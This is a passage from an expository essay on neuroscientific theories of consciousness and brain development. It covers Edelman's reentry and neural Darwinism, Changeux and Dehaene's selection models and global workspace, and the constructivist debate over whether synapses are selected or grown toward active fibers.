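It is harder to say whether primary consciousness requires experiential selection, because Edelman used "selection" in two senses. The first is the lasting change in synapses that builds up value-category memory. Most of this change has already happened, and it probably doesn't have to continue for a person to stay conscious. Cooper mentions Edelman's reference to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form lasting memories of events but is plainly aware of his surroundings. The second is competition between circuits from one moment to the next, which is part of the conscious process itself. Edelman wrote in 2003 that selection occurs among the circuits of the core as experience unfolds, and in 1993 he had already called reentry a "higher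 order selectional process".

Degeneracy supplied the variants on which earlier selection acted, and it still allows several circuits to do similar work, which should make the process more reliable. But Edelman's account doesn't establish that a brain with only one circuit for each experience would be unconscious. The dynamic core does need a large number of distinguishable states, which is a different requirement from having several circuits for the same job.

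Past value signals shaped the memory. Edelman described current perceptual categorization as "value-free" until it interacts with that memory, so a new value signal doesn't have to accompany every perception. But value systems also influence how the whole cortex fires. Fehlinger (2000) reports Edelman and Tononi's view that the cortex changes from its waking pattern to that of deep sleep as activity in some of these systems falls. In this role, value is more like a background condition for consciousness, such as oxygen.

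Edelman's theory most clearly requires memory and reentry, because it explains the conscious scene as the interaction between value-category memory and current perception. The reentrant fibers must carry signals that vary. They are still present in dreamless sleep, but Edelman thought experience fades then because most of the cortex fires in the same slow rhythm.

Francis Crick objected that reentry is too common to explain much. Fehlinger (2000), in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (5 of 6)*, quotes his complaint that "it is difficult to find a pathway that is not reentrant". This is a good objection to the claim that any reentry produces experience, but a weaker one to Edelman's more specific proposal of a loop between perception and a memory shaped by value.

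In mammals, the process takes place in the thalamocortical system, though Edelman and Tononi wrote that a suitable cluster might extend into other brain regions. Edelman also concluded that animals without "a cortex or its equivalent" lack primary consciousness, but only if the brain systems in his model were the only way it could evolve. These qualifications suggest he cared more about how the tissue is organized than about which tissue it is. He still expected "severe (but not unique) constraints" on the design of any conscious artifact, because brain function depends on intricate anatomy and chemistry.

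The body's role is less certain. Edelman and Tononi thought that the earliest conscious discriminations concern the body, and Fehlinger (2000), in *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (2 of 6)*, quotes Edelman's view that a global mapping builds up only if exploratory movement continues. But Edelman and Tononi accepted that people blinded by retinal damage can still dream in color if the relevant part of the cortex is intact, so experience doesn't always need current signals from the sense organ concerned. These passages don't settle whether an adult brain could remain conscious if it lost every signal from the body.

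### Three test cases

The immune system works by selection but has no reentry. It is also degenerate and has a kind of memory, since it responds faster to a pathogen it has encountered before. If selection were enough for experience, the immune system would be conscious, and Edelman's account gives no reason to think it is. The immune system also lacks maps and perception, so this comparison doesn't show that reentry is the only thing missing.

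The opposite case is a reentrant network that an engineer designed and nobody trained or evolved. If it consisted only of two maps connected in both directions, then under Edelman's theory, it would not be conscious, because it would have no value-category memory. The case is harder if the engineer has specified every synapse, including the ones that make up such a memory. The network would then respond to a fig as if it had eaten hundreds of them, without ever having eaten one.

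Edelman wrote that someone could in principle simulate a brain with primary consciousness "by selective principles", provided that it had "the appropriate parts". In *Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, Krichmar (2021) recalls that Edelman also outlined steps toward a conscious artifact in 2006. The phrase "by selective principles" could be a requirement or just the only method he thought would work. He had practical reasons to favor selection, since no designer could foresee everything an animal will encounter. Those reasons make it very unlikely that anyone could build a fully designed network of this kind, but they leave open whether it would have experiences if someone did.

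The last case removes the practical difficulty. Suppose a machine instantly makes an exact copy of a woman's brain and body while she looks at a red cup. She once burned her hand on a hot cup, so she reaches for this one carefully. The copy has the same synapses and reaches just as carefully, although it has no history of development or learning and nothing has ever burned it.

Edelman wrote that "no two subjects can have identical core activity", because the number of possible patterns is enormous. This would be a good reason not to expect such a copy in nature, and the woman and her copy would soon differ anyway. But the copy can have experiences of its own without continuing to match hers exactly. If C′ is just a pattern of neural activity, and C′ entails C, then the copy sees the red cup.

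### Is selection part of experience or the way to it?

These cases leave at least three ways to understand the role of selection.

| Reading | Immune system | Fully designed network | Instant copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past selection only builds the circuits | Not conscious | Conscious if it has the right organization and activity | Conscious |
| Past selection is essential | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious at first |
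| Present selection among circuits is essential | Not conscious | Conscious if its circuits also compete in the right way | Conscious |

The best argument that consciousness doesn't require past selection comes from the mechanism itself. Edelman wrote that differences in qualia correlate with differences in neural structure and dynamics, and an exact copy of a brain would have the same structure and dynamics as the original. Similarly, natural selection explains why animals have eyes, but an eye works because of its present structure, so an exact copy would also work. On this reading, selection explains only how a brain acquired meaningful connections without a designer.

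This interpretation is a problem for Edelman because it makes his account of consciousness largely independent of neural Darwinism, and he presented the two as one theory. If neuronal groups turned out not to be the units of selection, or if brains developed mostly by directed growth, the reentrant loop could still produce experience. Some of his critics might welcome this independence.

The argument that past selection is essential starts with meaning. Edelman objected that a computer's states mean something only because a programmer has assigned them a meaning. A monkey's brain activity concerns figs because the monkey has seen, handled and eaten figs, and because their effects on its body mattered. In the designed network, the same activity would get its meaning only from the engineer. The philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar argument in 1987 about an exact copy of himself that lightning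 creates in a swamp. He held that the copy would have no thoughts, since it had never encountered the things its words seemed to be about.

Some of Edelman's language supports the view that history is essential to consciousness. In 2003 he wrote that an animal's "phenotypic properties and life history" enable it to know what it is like to be that animal. A&O's *CONSCIOUSNESS*, a list of theories, summarizes neural Darwinism as a theory of reentrant interactions "reflecting a history of value-dependent learning events". But "enable" and "reflecting" are both compatible with history mattering only through its effects on the brain, all of which the copy has. Davidson's argument is also about thought, and a creature might feel pain without having thoughts about anything. If history were essential, C′ alone would not entail C, unless activity only counted as C′ when it had the right past. It would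 also be hard to say when the copy became conscious, because it would start to acquire its own history at once and it's unclear how much it would need.

The case for present selection relies on Edelman's descriptions of the brain during experience, in which many potentially active circuits compete and reentry strengthens some patterns at the expense of others. The resulting conscious scene is one of a huge number of possible scenes. This reading keeps selection at the center of the theory without making experience depend on events that have left no further trace. Its weakness is that "selection" could become too broad. Rolling a die also produces one of several possible outcomes, so this reading must require competition and amplification among circuits. Even then, this kind of selection differs from the kind that permanently changes synapses.

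The first and last readings are compatible, and together they probably fit Edelman's texts best. If both are right, real brains acquire suitable circuits through selection during development and learning, and the competition among active circuits is part of experience itself. A different past could have led to the same experience if it had produced the same brain.

### Discrimination and feeling

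Even if Edelman identified the right process, he may have explained how the brain discriminates between things without explaining why this feels like anything. In a simple version of the problem, he and Tononi asked why only a person has an experience when both a person and a photodiode, an electronic light sensor, can distinguish light from dark.

Their answer was that the photodiode has only two possible states, light and dark. For a person, seeing darkness rules out billions of other possible states, including every other sight, sound and smell. Having many states is not enough. A television showing static also passes through many patterns, but the differences between them have no effect on the television. In a conscious brain, the state of one part affects what the other parts do.

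Neurons that track blood pressure make discriminations that people don't feel, while neurons that respond to warmth contribute to a feeling of warmth. Edelman and Tononi proposed that the difference arises because the blood-pressure neurons work separately from the dynamic core. If they are right, the theory can predict which discriminations a person will be aware of.

Edelman's account of the core may be correct in every detail, but it doesn't explain why activity there feels like anything. Cooper compares Edelman's step from brain processes to qualia with trying to show that the butler ought not to have committed a crime by describing very thoroughly how he did it. *Specific mechanisms linking network information processing to the generation of qualia*, a 2025 article, finds that theories of consciousness generally lack a specific account of how neural activity leads to experience.

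Edelman thought the question was badly framed. A theory of hurricanes is not a hurricane, he wrote, and no one should expect a theory of color vision to make its readers see red. He is right, but the objection doesn't depend on that expectation. A good theory of hurricanes explains why warm water and moving air produce strong winds, and anyone who understands it is no longer puzzled about why the wind blows. A complete description of C′ doesn't seem to remove the puzzle about experience in the same way.

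His better reply was that physicists make progress without having explained why there is something rather than nothing. Neuroscientists could likewise accept the link between C′ and C as a basic fact and investigate which kinds of activity have it. This is a reasonable way to do science, but it gives up on explaining the link. In 2011 Edelman, Gally and Baars wrote that the "truly hard problem" was to explain biologically how the brain entails consciousness. As one reader commented on Conscious Entities, that is very close to the problem they believed they had already dealt with.

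## Changeux's selection of synapses and his route to the global workspace

Jean-Pierre Changeux also went from a theory of selection to a theory of consciousness, but he started from single synapses and reached a different view of which brain activity is conscious.

Like Edelman, Changeux first came across the idea of selection while studying molecules. In the early 1960s, as a student of the biologist Jacques Monod in Paris, he worked on proteins that change shape when a chemical signal binds to them. In 1965 Monod, Changeux and Jeffries Wyman proposed that such a protein already switches between a few shapes, and that the signal holds it in the one that fits best. The alternative was that the signal molds the protein into a new shape. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Changeux describes their proposal as Darwinian selection and the alternative as instruction.

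Around 1970 he applied the same contrast to the growing brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that early visual experience affects the visual cortex, and they thought experience confirmed connections formed in an innate pattern. Changeux thought this gave genes too large a role. He suggested that nerve fibers first form a variable surplus of connections, and activity then determines which ones remain.

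### Three states of a synapse

Changeux, Philippe Courrège and Antoine Danchin turned this suggestion into a mathematical model in 1973, and Changeux and Danchin developed its biological side in 1976. They called the process selective stabilization. In the model, a synapse can be labile, stable or regressed. Labile and stable synapses both transmit signals. A labile synapse can become stable, or it can regress and permanently stop transmitting. A stable synapse can become labile again.

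The change depends on all the signals that reach the receiving cell over a certain period, so a synapse's survival depends partly on the activity of the others. The simplest example is in muscle, where a fiber has three to five nerve endings in a newborn rat but only one in an adult. Pierre Benoit and Changeux found in the 1970s that activity at the junction controls the loss of the surplus endings. This finding doesn't settle whether most of the brain develops the same way, and constructivists disagree with Changeux about that.

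Genes still determine which connections can form and how synapses respond to activity, limits that Changeux calls the genetic envelope. Activity selects the final wiring from the possible connections. In *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher Brain Functions*, Changeux calls this process "epigenesis", in Conrad Waddington's older sense of how genes and their surroundings together produce an organism's traits. The word now often suggests chemical marks on DNA.

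The 1973 paper also contains a "theorem of variability", according to which different experiences can leave networks with different wiring but the same behavior. Suppose two genetically identical mice each start with two relay neurons, P and Q, that can carry a signal from a paw to the muscle that lifts it. In one mouse, early activity happens to favor the synapses through P, and those through Q regress. In the other, the synapses through Q survive instead. Both mice lift the paw when something pricks it.

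The theorem is about the model, so it shows that this outcome is possible but not how common it is in real brains. Farisco, Evers and Changeux call the result degeneracy, Edelman's term, in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024). But each mouse ends up with only one pathway, so this isn't the degeneracy within one animal that Edelman's theory requires, and neither was the case of the lobsters' pyloric circuits.

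Changeux extended the idea to learning in general. *Universal Selection Theory and the Second Darwinian Revolution* quotes his statement that to learn is "to stabilize preestablished synaptic combinations, and to eliminate the surplus." This claim goes further than Edelman's experiential selection, which removes little or nothing. Eliminating synapses also seems too slow to explain some kinds of learning, since a person can try three ways of opening a jar in ten seconds.

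### Patterns of activity as variants

In *Neuronal Man* (1983), Changeux proposed a faster kind of selection, in which the variants are patterns of activity. Groups of neurons that fire spontaneously combine into short-lived patterns, which he called pre-representations. A pattern lasts if it matches the activity coming from the senses, and he called this match resonance. On this view, the brain produces guesses about the world and keeps the ones that fit. As in his theory of synapse selection, a surplus of variants exists before selection begins. A successful pattern could then leave a lasting trace in the synapses.

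Changeux tested this idea with Stanislas Dehaene, who had trained in mathematics before turning to psychology. In *Neural networks that learn temporal sequences by selection*, Dehaene, Changeux and Nadal (1987) used the development of sparrow song as their example. A young sparrow first produces almost shapeless sounds. It then sings four or five times as many syllables as its species needs, and finally drops the extra ones.

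Their simulated network contained clusters that each represented about 100 neurons, which they compared to Edelman's groups. Its basic device had three neurons, A, B and C. A could excite B only if C had been active for about a tenth of a second just beforehand, so B responded to the sequence "C, then A". Chains of these devices could recognize or produce longer sequences.

The network learned a tune in three steps:

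1. Internal clusters produced almost random sequences of notes.
2. A middle layer combined these sequences with weak signals from the tune outside. Activity there became strong and steady only when the two happened to match.
3. During these matches, connections that had contributed to the right note became stronger. Connections that kept disturbing the sequence gradually weakened.

After training, the mismatches had disappeared, and the network could supply a missing note at the end of a familiar tune.

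In the most useful test, the researchers removed the internal connection that would have let note 2 follow directly after note 1, then played 1-2-3. The network failed to learn this sequence and could learn only a version with an extra 3 after the 1. Selection predicts this failure because a system can select only from the variants it already has.

However, the result depended on keeping the outside signals weak. Dehaene and colleagues wrote that stronger signals would impose their own pattern on the network, which would then be processing "instructions". In this model, selection therefore differs from instruction partly in how much weight the senses get. The network was also small, with at most 50 clusters, and the researchers did not study how its abilities would change with size.

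### Trying and dropping rules

Resonance works for tunes because a tune can match a sound, but a rule such as "sort by color" doesn't look or sound like anything. From 1989, Dehaene and Changeux therefore used reward signals to select rules. A positive signal stabilized the current pre-representation, while a punishment signal disrupted it and started a search for another.

Their 1991 network performed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to examine people with damage to the frontal lobes. *[Re] The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, a later replication, explains that the person matches cards to four reference cards by color, shape or number. A card with three red stars could go with one red triangle, two green stars or three yellow crosses. Nobody tells the person the rule, and it can change without warning.

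In the network, each rule had its own cluster of neurons. If the "shape" cluster was active and the answer was wrong, the punishment signal weakened the connections that kept that cluster active, and another cluster took over. The network also stored recently rejected rules, so it did not keep returning to them, and it could test a rule internally before acting on it. When Dehaene and Changeux damaged the network, it made mistakes like those of patients with frontal damage, such as sticking to a rule that no longer worked.

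Here the network selected from only a few candidates, all supplied by the designers. Changeux and Dehaene (1998) extended the scheme to the Tower of London, a planning puzzle, with rewards that could come from outside or from the network's own evaluation. But the larger problem was to find a rule that nobody had built in.

### The 1998 workspace model

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux took up this problem with the Stroop task in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (1998). In the hard version of the task, a person has to name the ink color of a color word printed in a different color, such as "green" in red ink. Most people find this difficult because reading is automatic.

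The simulated network had specialized processors for four words, four ink colors and four spoken answers. The connections from words to answers were stronger than those from colors to answers. A separate set of workspace units had patchy, partly random connections to the processors. Naming a color alone or reading a word did not require the workspace.

When the researchers switched the network to the hard version, it kept reading the words and made errors. Each error raised a "vigilance" signal, which made the workspace more active. It also halved the short-term strength of the connections between workspace units that were active together, so the current pattern tended to collapse and another could replace it. For lasting changes, the model used the rule

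Δw = ε R a (2b − 1)

where Δw is the change in a connection's strength, and a and b are the activity of the sending and receiving units, from 0 to 1. R is +1 after a correct answer and −1 after an error, and ε sets the speed of learning. A connection between two highly active units therefore strengthened after a correct answer and weakened after an error.

In the run Dehaene and colleagues describe, the search took about 30 trials. The workspace then settled into a pattern that amplified the ink color and suppressed the word. With more practice, the direct connection from color to answer became strong enough to produce the answer on its own, and the workspace became inactive.

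The network always found a working pattern, usually within 5 to 50 trials, but its details differed from run to run, much as one would expect from the variability theorem. Dehaene and colleagues thought the patchy starting connections were crucial because they ensured that some part of the workspace already had suitable links for reward to "selectively stabilize". The vocabulary of 1973 still fits, although synapses now changed in strength and did not have to disappear.

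This is better evidence for selection than the card-sorting network because no unit stood for the rule at the start. The designers still chose a starting layout that made success likely, and the task had only four colors. The model also concerned mental effort, and the paper states that it was not meant as a complete account of consciousness.

### The global neuronal workspace and ignition

The global neuronal workspace is a network of neurons with long axons that connects the brain's specialized processors and makes selected information available to all of them. Dehaene (2026) traces the idea to Bernard Baars, who described a system of limited capacity that broadcasts the output of one coalition of processors at a time. Changeux and Dehaene added the neurons, which link processors for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. When information about a red cup enters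 the workspace, the person can name the cup, reach for it, remember it or decide that it is too hot. According to the theory, this availability makes the information conscious. The processors can also do a great deal of other work without awareness.

Ignition is the sudden change in neural activity that occurs when information enters the workspace. Suppose a word flashes on a screen, followed at once by shapes that make it hard to see. Activity first spreads through the visual areas whether or not the viewer notices the word. According to Farisco and colleagues, activity in the two cases begins to differ about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the word appears. If the viewer sees the word, activity surges, especially in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. In the theory, neurons in distant areas excite each other, which sustains the pattern, and inhibit competing patterns. Researchers still dispute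 whether ignition produces the experience or only allows the person to report it.

Ignition selects one pattern over others, but that pattern need not have been rewarded first. An engineer could also design a network that ignites and broadcasts without any trial and error. So, as in Edelman's theory, past selection may do no more than build the circuits.

### Where Changeux and Edelman differ

In Changeux's theory selection acts on synapses, and in Edelman's it acts on groups of neurons, but the two accounts overlap. The 1987 network started with ready-made clusters and changed the bundles of synapses between them, and Edelman relied on changes in synapses to strengthen his groups. The clearest difference is that Changeux's original theory predicts that learning during development removes surplus connections, whereas Edelman's secondary repertoire could form with every connection still in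 place.

Two-way signaling is central to both theories of consciousness, but its function differs. The workspace model's connections run in both directions, as Edelman and Gally's definition of reentry requires. For Edelman, reentry between current perception and value-category memory creates the conscious scene. For Changeux, two-way connections keep one pattern active and broadcast it, and signals from the workspace strengthen some processors and suppress others. This looks more like executive control than anything in Edelman's account does.

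Edelman and Changeux also emphasize different parts of the brain. Edelman's dynamic core can form across much of the thalamocortical system. Changeux and Dehaene give more weight to the prefrontal and parietal cortex, because these areas are rich in the upper-layer neurons that send long axons to other areas. They don't treat either region as a master area, and their workspace includes loops through the thalamus. But if Changeux is right, damage to the prefrontal cortex should affect consciousness more than it would if Edelman is right.

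Edelman and Changeux both used computer simulations, but Edelman objected to calling the brain a computer, while Dehaene and colleagues called the processors and the workspace "computational spaces". Changeux and Dehaene (2008) presented the workspace as a formal model, with simulated neurons, cortical columns and long-range connections. Changeux recalls that he and Dehaene agreed from the start that a model was worth building only if it performed a defined task that experimenters could also give to people or animals. This made their models easier to test than Edelman's, but it also made the tasks narrower.

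### Changeux on artificial consciousness

Changeux uses computational models, but he is not confident that computers will be conscious. Farisco and colleagues argue that no computational model can fully describe a brain. They rule out replicating human consciousness with present AI but leave open some other form of artificial consciousness. They use the human brain as a benchmark but do not claim that a conscious machine must share all its features.

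Many of the features they find missing come from Changeux's earlier work. A human brain develops for about 25 years after birth, and during that time about half its synapses form and experience selects among them. The brain is also spontaneously active, and rewards and emotions give its activity value. Its chemistry is far more varied than a computer's, and drugs that act on that chemistry can change or abolish consciousness. They write that "Computers have no pharmacology", which is true but doesn't establish that consciousness requires a pharmacology.

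They suggest that subjective experience arises from this long development. As with Edelman, this could mean either that the history itself is essential or only that it produces the right organization. The second reading fits better with their refusal to rule out artificial consciousness.

Farisco and colleagues also divide consciousness into four stages. The first, "minimal consciousness", which they attribute to rats and mice, involves moving spontaneously, forming and storing representations, and using them to explore, approach or avoid things. The second, a "recursive" stage found in vervet monkeys, adds the ability to hold several representations in mind at once. The third and fourth are self-consciousness and reflective consciousness. They thought the AI of 2024 might reach the minimal stage and perhaps show some features of the recursive one, but not reach either of the last two.

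This is hard to reconcile with their claim that current AI seems unable to reproduce subjective experience. The two are compatible if minimal consciousness is just a set of abilities. But they also say that a human fetus at 25 to 30 weeks would feel pain and would therefore show signs of minimal consciousness, which suggests that the term includes feeling. It would help to follow their own advice, which is to avoid using the word "consciousness" for both people and machines for the time being, and to say exactly which abilities or experiences a claim about a machine refers to.

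## The constructivist case: whether brains develop by selection or by directed growth

Edelman and Changeux both thought that circuits must exist before activity can select among them. Constructivists think activity also helps build the circuits, by making nerve fibers and dendrites grow in particular places. Dale Purves, Leonard White and David Riddle asked in the title of a 1996 article whether neural development is Darwinian, and answered that it mostly isn't. Quartz and Sejnowski (1997) then argued the constructivist case at length in *The neural basis of cognitive development*, which the journal printed alongside replies from critics and supporters.

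Selectionists accept that brains grow, so the dispute is about what guides the growth. In one of the replies, Purves pointed to evidence that especially active parts of the developing touch system grow more than less active parts. A selectionist can accept this if activity only increases the amount of growth and selection then weakens or removes whatever proves useless. The constructivist case requires activity to affect where the new branches go.

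### Growth toward active fibers

Human neurons keep growing for years after birth. In one type of cell in the frontal cortex, the dendrites around the cell body have a total length of about 200 micrometers at birth, 2,000 at six months, 3,000 at two years and nearly 7,000 in adulthood. More than half of this growth happens after age two, when a child is learning to speak in sentences, count and get along with other people.

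Some dendrites also seem to grow toward particular kinds of input. In part of a cat's visual cortex, fibers carrying signals from the left and right eyes end in alternating strips called ocular dominance columns. The dendrites of cells near a border mostly stay on their own side of it. Frogs normally have no such strips, but Katz and Constantine-Paton studied frogs that had grown a third eye after embryonic surgery. Fibers from two eyes then shared one visual area and separated into strips, and the dendrites there likewise mostly stayed on one side of the new borders. Frogs can't have inherited a plan for this arrangement, so the dendrites were probably responding to the tendency of fibers from the same eye to fire together.

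Mooney and colleagues removed the eyes of newborn hamsters and examined a part of the midbrain that normally handles vision. Its cells extended their dendrites toward fibers carrying touch signals, and most of the cells came to respond to touch.

### Why growth might help a learner

Quartz and Sejnowski also argued that growth makes a system better at learning. The 1987 song-learning network couldn't learn a tune that required a connection it lacked, but a network able to grow that connection could have.

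A learner could start with a very large network, but such a network can represent so many different rules that it may need a huge number of examples to rule out the wrong ones. A small network needs fewer examples but may be unable to represent the right rule. The constructivist learner starts small and adds units only while its errors remain too large. Quartz and Sejnowski cite proofs that a network growing at a suitable rate can learn almost any mapping from inputs to outputs, and that growth makes it feasible to solve some training problems that are intractable for a fixed-size network.

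The proofs are about artificial networks, so they don't show that brains learn this way. One commentator added that they cover only networks in which signals run forward, and that learning a grammar requires loops. The argument against fixed networks looks weaker than it did in 1997, because large language models have since learned grammar very well even though their designers fixed the number of connections before training. But these models need far more language than a child hears, so growth might still help to explain why children learn from so little.

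### The selectionists' reply

Olaf Sporns, George Reeke, Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz and Stanislas Dehaene all complained that Quartz and Sejnowski had caricatured selection as a process in which the brain first overproduces connections and then prunes them. In the theories they defended, growth and selection overlap. Sporns said they do so throughout life. Reeke added that selection can weaken a synapse without removing it, which leaves the synapse available if conditions change. This is a good defense of Edelman's theory but a poorer one of Changeux's selective stabilization, which did rely on removing surplus connections.

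Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene offered another explanation for growth that looks directed. Suppose a dendrite sprouts branches at random, and those that miss the active fibers soon disappear. After several rounds, all the remaining branches will lie near active fibers, although nothing guided them there. Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene also objected to Quartz and Sejnowski's talk of dendrites "looking for" input, which treats a dendrite as if it had a mind. The immune system's responses look intelligent too, but they result from selection.

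Selectionists also had a behavioral example. Young babies can distinguish speech sounds that the language around them doesn't use, but lose this ability by about 10 to 12 months. This looks like selection from a surplus of abilities. However, a baby could lose an ability because some connections weaken or because new ones interfere with it, so the example is weak evidence of how the connections arose.

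Reeke also thought directed growth put the effect before the cause. A synapse carries no signals until it exists, so its own activity can't determine where it forms. He compared the idea to a mutation that occurs because it would be useful. This objection seems too strong, since a dendrite could respond to chemicals from active fibers nearby before any synapse connects them. Quartz and Sejnowski had proposed a similar mechanism using nitric oxide, a gas that Edelman's group had suggested as a signal between neighboring synapses. Reeke answered that the gas spreads too widely to determine what happens to individual synapses.

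In 2011 Kwon and Sabatini found a more precise signal in young mouse cortex. They used a laser to release glutamate, the main excitatory neurotransmitter there, at spots beside a dendrite. New spines, the tiny bumps on dendrites where most excitatory synapses form, grew at those spots. A chemical that active fibers release can therefore direct growth quite precisely. But the researchers chose where to release it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a brain's normal growth happens this way.

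In their response, Quartz and Sejnowski wrote that the issue was whether activity helps to determine which connections form, not how many waves of growth occur. They quoted Changeux and Dehaene's 1989 statement that "activity does not create novel connections", a claim that Kwon and Sabatini's result now makes hard to defend as a general rule. But Quartz and Sejnowski also accepted that a fiber growing through dense tissue may not reach a suitable target, so some growth will miss and have to be undone. By the end of the exchange, they admitted that it was unclear whether the two theories differed.

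### Counting synapses

Much of the argument concerns how many synapses a brain has at different ages. In 1986 Pasko Rakic and colleagues reported that synapse density in five regions of the monkey cortex peaked between two and four months of age and then fell steeply. Selectionists welcomed this as evidence of a surplus followed by pruning. But in a larger study in 1994, the same laboratory found a different pattern in the prefrontal cortex, where density peaked at about two months, stayed high until puberty and then declined slowly until at least the age of 20.

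The early human evidence was limited. Peter Huttenlocher's 1979 study of the frontal cortex covered 21 brains from people aged from birth to 91, but none from children between one and five or between eight and fifteen. It found no significant difference in synaptic density between the ages of one and eight. Quartz and Sejnowski concluded that pruning could hardly explain what children learn in those years.

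A later study by Petanjek and colleagues (2011) suggests that the surplus is larger. It found two to three times as many spines per length of dendrite in children's prefrontal cortex as in adults'. The density began to fall at puberty and kept falling through the twenties. This is good evidence that the human brain eliminates many synapses, but most of the loss comes too late to explain how a four-year-old learns to talk.

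Synapse density can also be misleading, because it can fall while the total number of synapses rises. If a cell's dendrites grow from 3,000 to 7,000 micrometers while the density of synapses along them halves, the cell ends up with about 17 percent more synapses. If the density instead falls to a third, the cell has about 22 percent fewer. To know whether cells lose synapses overall, researchers therefore need to measure both density and dendritic growth in the same cells.

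Even a perfect count of the total wouldn't settle the dispute. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses at the start of a month and 900 at the end. At least three processes could produce this result:

| Process | Synapses lost | Synapses gained | Where new synapses form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning a surplus | 100 | 0 | Nowhere |
| Random growth followed by selection | 400 | 300 | Anywhere within reach |
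| Directed growth with turnover | 400 | 300 | Mostly beside active fibers |

A flat curve is just as ambiguous. Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene drew several overlapping waves of overproduction and loss that added up to an almost constant total. The steady density in the children Huttenlocher studied could therefore hide a great deal of either selection or directed growth.

### Following single fibers and spines

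Studies of individual fibers are more informative than totals. The standard example of elimination is the junction between nerve and muscle, where Changeux had studied the loss of surplus nerve endings. But textbook accounts also describe nerve fibers there becoming more complex as the animal develops, so growth accompanies loss even in the standard example.

Ocular dominance columns used to be another standard example. Early researchers injected a radioactive tracer into one eye and saw that its fibers spread widely through the visual cortex at first and occupied separate strips later. This suggested that fibers started with too many branches and lost the misplaced ones. But the tracer couldn't show individual fibers. When Antonini and Stryker (1993) stained single fibers in kittens, they found that the fibers lost some branches but grew far more than they lost. In the first week that the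 two eyes' fibers were separating, the median number of branch points per fiber rose from 34.5 to 96, and total branch length rose from about 7.5 to 12.8 millimeters.

Closing one eye of a young cat reduces that eye's share of the cortex. Friedlander and colleagues (1991) found that fibers serving the closed eye had mostly failed to grow, while those serving the open eye had grown faster and farther than usual. This result favors the constructivists because lack of activity seems to have prevented growth, whereas the pruning account explains the closed eye's smaller share by its fibers losing territory they already held.

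The evidence from learning in older animals is more mixed. In 1990 Black and colleagues trained rats on difficult movements and found 25 percent more synapses on certain neurons in the cerebellum. Rats that only exercised grew extra blood vessels but had no significant increase in synapses. Quartz and Sejnowski thought it unlikely that an adult brain keeps building this many spare synapses in case it needs them. That is reasonable, since building synapses takes resources, but learning doesn't always add them. In guinea fowl chicks that had learned to recognize a sound soon after hatching, some neurons had fewer spines than before.

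Xu and colleagues (2009) tracked spines in living mice that were learning to reach for seeds. New spines appeared in the motor cortex within an hour of the start of training. Over the following days, the mice lost more of their older spines than usual, and spine density returned to its original level. The new spines were more likely to survive if training continued, and many lasted long after it stopped. The survival of some spines and the loss of others looks like selection. The burst of new spines shows that learning promotes growth, but it does not show whether the spines grew in the right places or grew at random, after which practice stabilized the useful ones.

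### Activity before experience

Selection requires existing patterns to select from, and recent work has looked for organized brain activity that precedes any relevant experience. Some of this work concerns the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. As a rat runs along a track, certain hippocampal neurons fire one after another, each at its own place. Several groups have reported similar sequences, called preplay, in resting rats that have never seen the track. If preplay is real, the brain may match new places to sequences it already has, which would be very close to what Edelman and Changeux had in mind. But Silva, Feng and Foster found no preplay in 2015, and concluded that the sequences depend on experience of the track.

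An adult rat has also explored other places, which could have shaped its resting sequences. Studies of younger animals partly avoid this problem. In the third week after birth, the hippocampus of young rodents produces sequences like those that later occur when the animals run in a straight line, and further experience during that week doesn't improve them.

In 2025, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues looked for firing sequences in tissue that had never had any sensory experience (*Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*). They recorded from brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, using a chip with thousands of electrodes. The neurons fired in bursts lasting several hundred milliseconds. In eight human organoids, an average of 28 percent of the recorded neurons fired in every burst, in much the same order each time. The researchers found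 similar sequences in mouse organoids and in slices of touch cortex from newborn mice, but none in flat cultures of mouse neurons, which lack the brain's three-dimensional organization.

Experience can't have produced the sequences in the organoids, but activity might have. Organoids are active without any input, and this activity could have guided growth or eliminated connections as the tissue developed. Quartz and Sejnowski explicitly allowed for such effects before birth. In the preprint, van der Molen and colleagues attributed the sequences to an "innate" architecture that arises as neurons form. In the journal version, they dropped "innate" and referred to development in general, which fits their evidence better. UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced the finding as a sign that the brain is "preconfigured with instructions" for dealing with the world, but no one has matched anything in the organoids'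 firing to anything in the world.

Other researchers have also blocked neural activity. *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* describes zebrafish raised in a drug that silences neurons. After the researchers washed the drug out, the fish could swim and follow moving patterns. The article also cites mouse embryos whose brain anatomy looked normal even though no neuron could release neurotransmitter. Later work in cats identified a molecular mechanism for forming ocular dominance columns, the example on which both selectionists and constructivists had relied. Some circuits therefore need neither selection by activity nor growth directed by it. But every zebrafish follows moving patterns, so we can infer little from this about how a child learns to read.

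These findings make it likely that brains start with organized activity, but a repertoire in Edelman's sense also has to contain variants. The most reliable neurons in the organoids fired in roughly the same order in every burst, which looks more like a fixed pattern than a set of variants. The other neurons' firing varied more and might supply the variants. The researchers gave the organoids nothing to learn, so the study can't show whether experience would strengthen some of these patterns over others.

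### How the two views combine

*Breeding novel solutions in the brain* reports that experiments have confirmed selection among neurons and connections during development. It also describes development as more constructivist than the first selectionist theories suggested, with repeated rounds of adding and losing neurons, and synapses that change throughout life. In a plausible combination of the two views, genes and spontaneous activity produce the first circuits, later activity influences where new branches form, and the connections that work are the most likely to last.

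This combination conflicts with Edelman's claim that the variants in a selective system arise independently of the environment that tests them. If activity puts most new synapses in suitable places, the variants are not independent, and selection plays a smaller role. The dispute is therefore partly about how much each process contributes, which researchers could measure by tracking the same connections for a long time.

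Suppose that 30 percent of the fibers within reach of a dendrite usually fire at the same time as the dendrite's neuron. If growth is random, about 30 of every 100 new synapses should form on those fibers. If that happens, and 80 percent of the synapses that survive a month later are on those fibers, selection caused the increase. If 80 of the 100 form there at the start and survive no better than the others, growth was directed. An intermediate result, such as 50 of the 100 forming there and 80 percent of the survivors being there a month later, would mean that both processes contribute.

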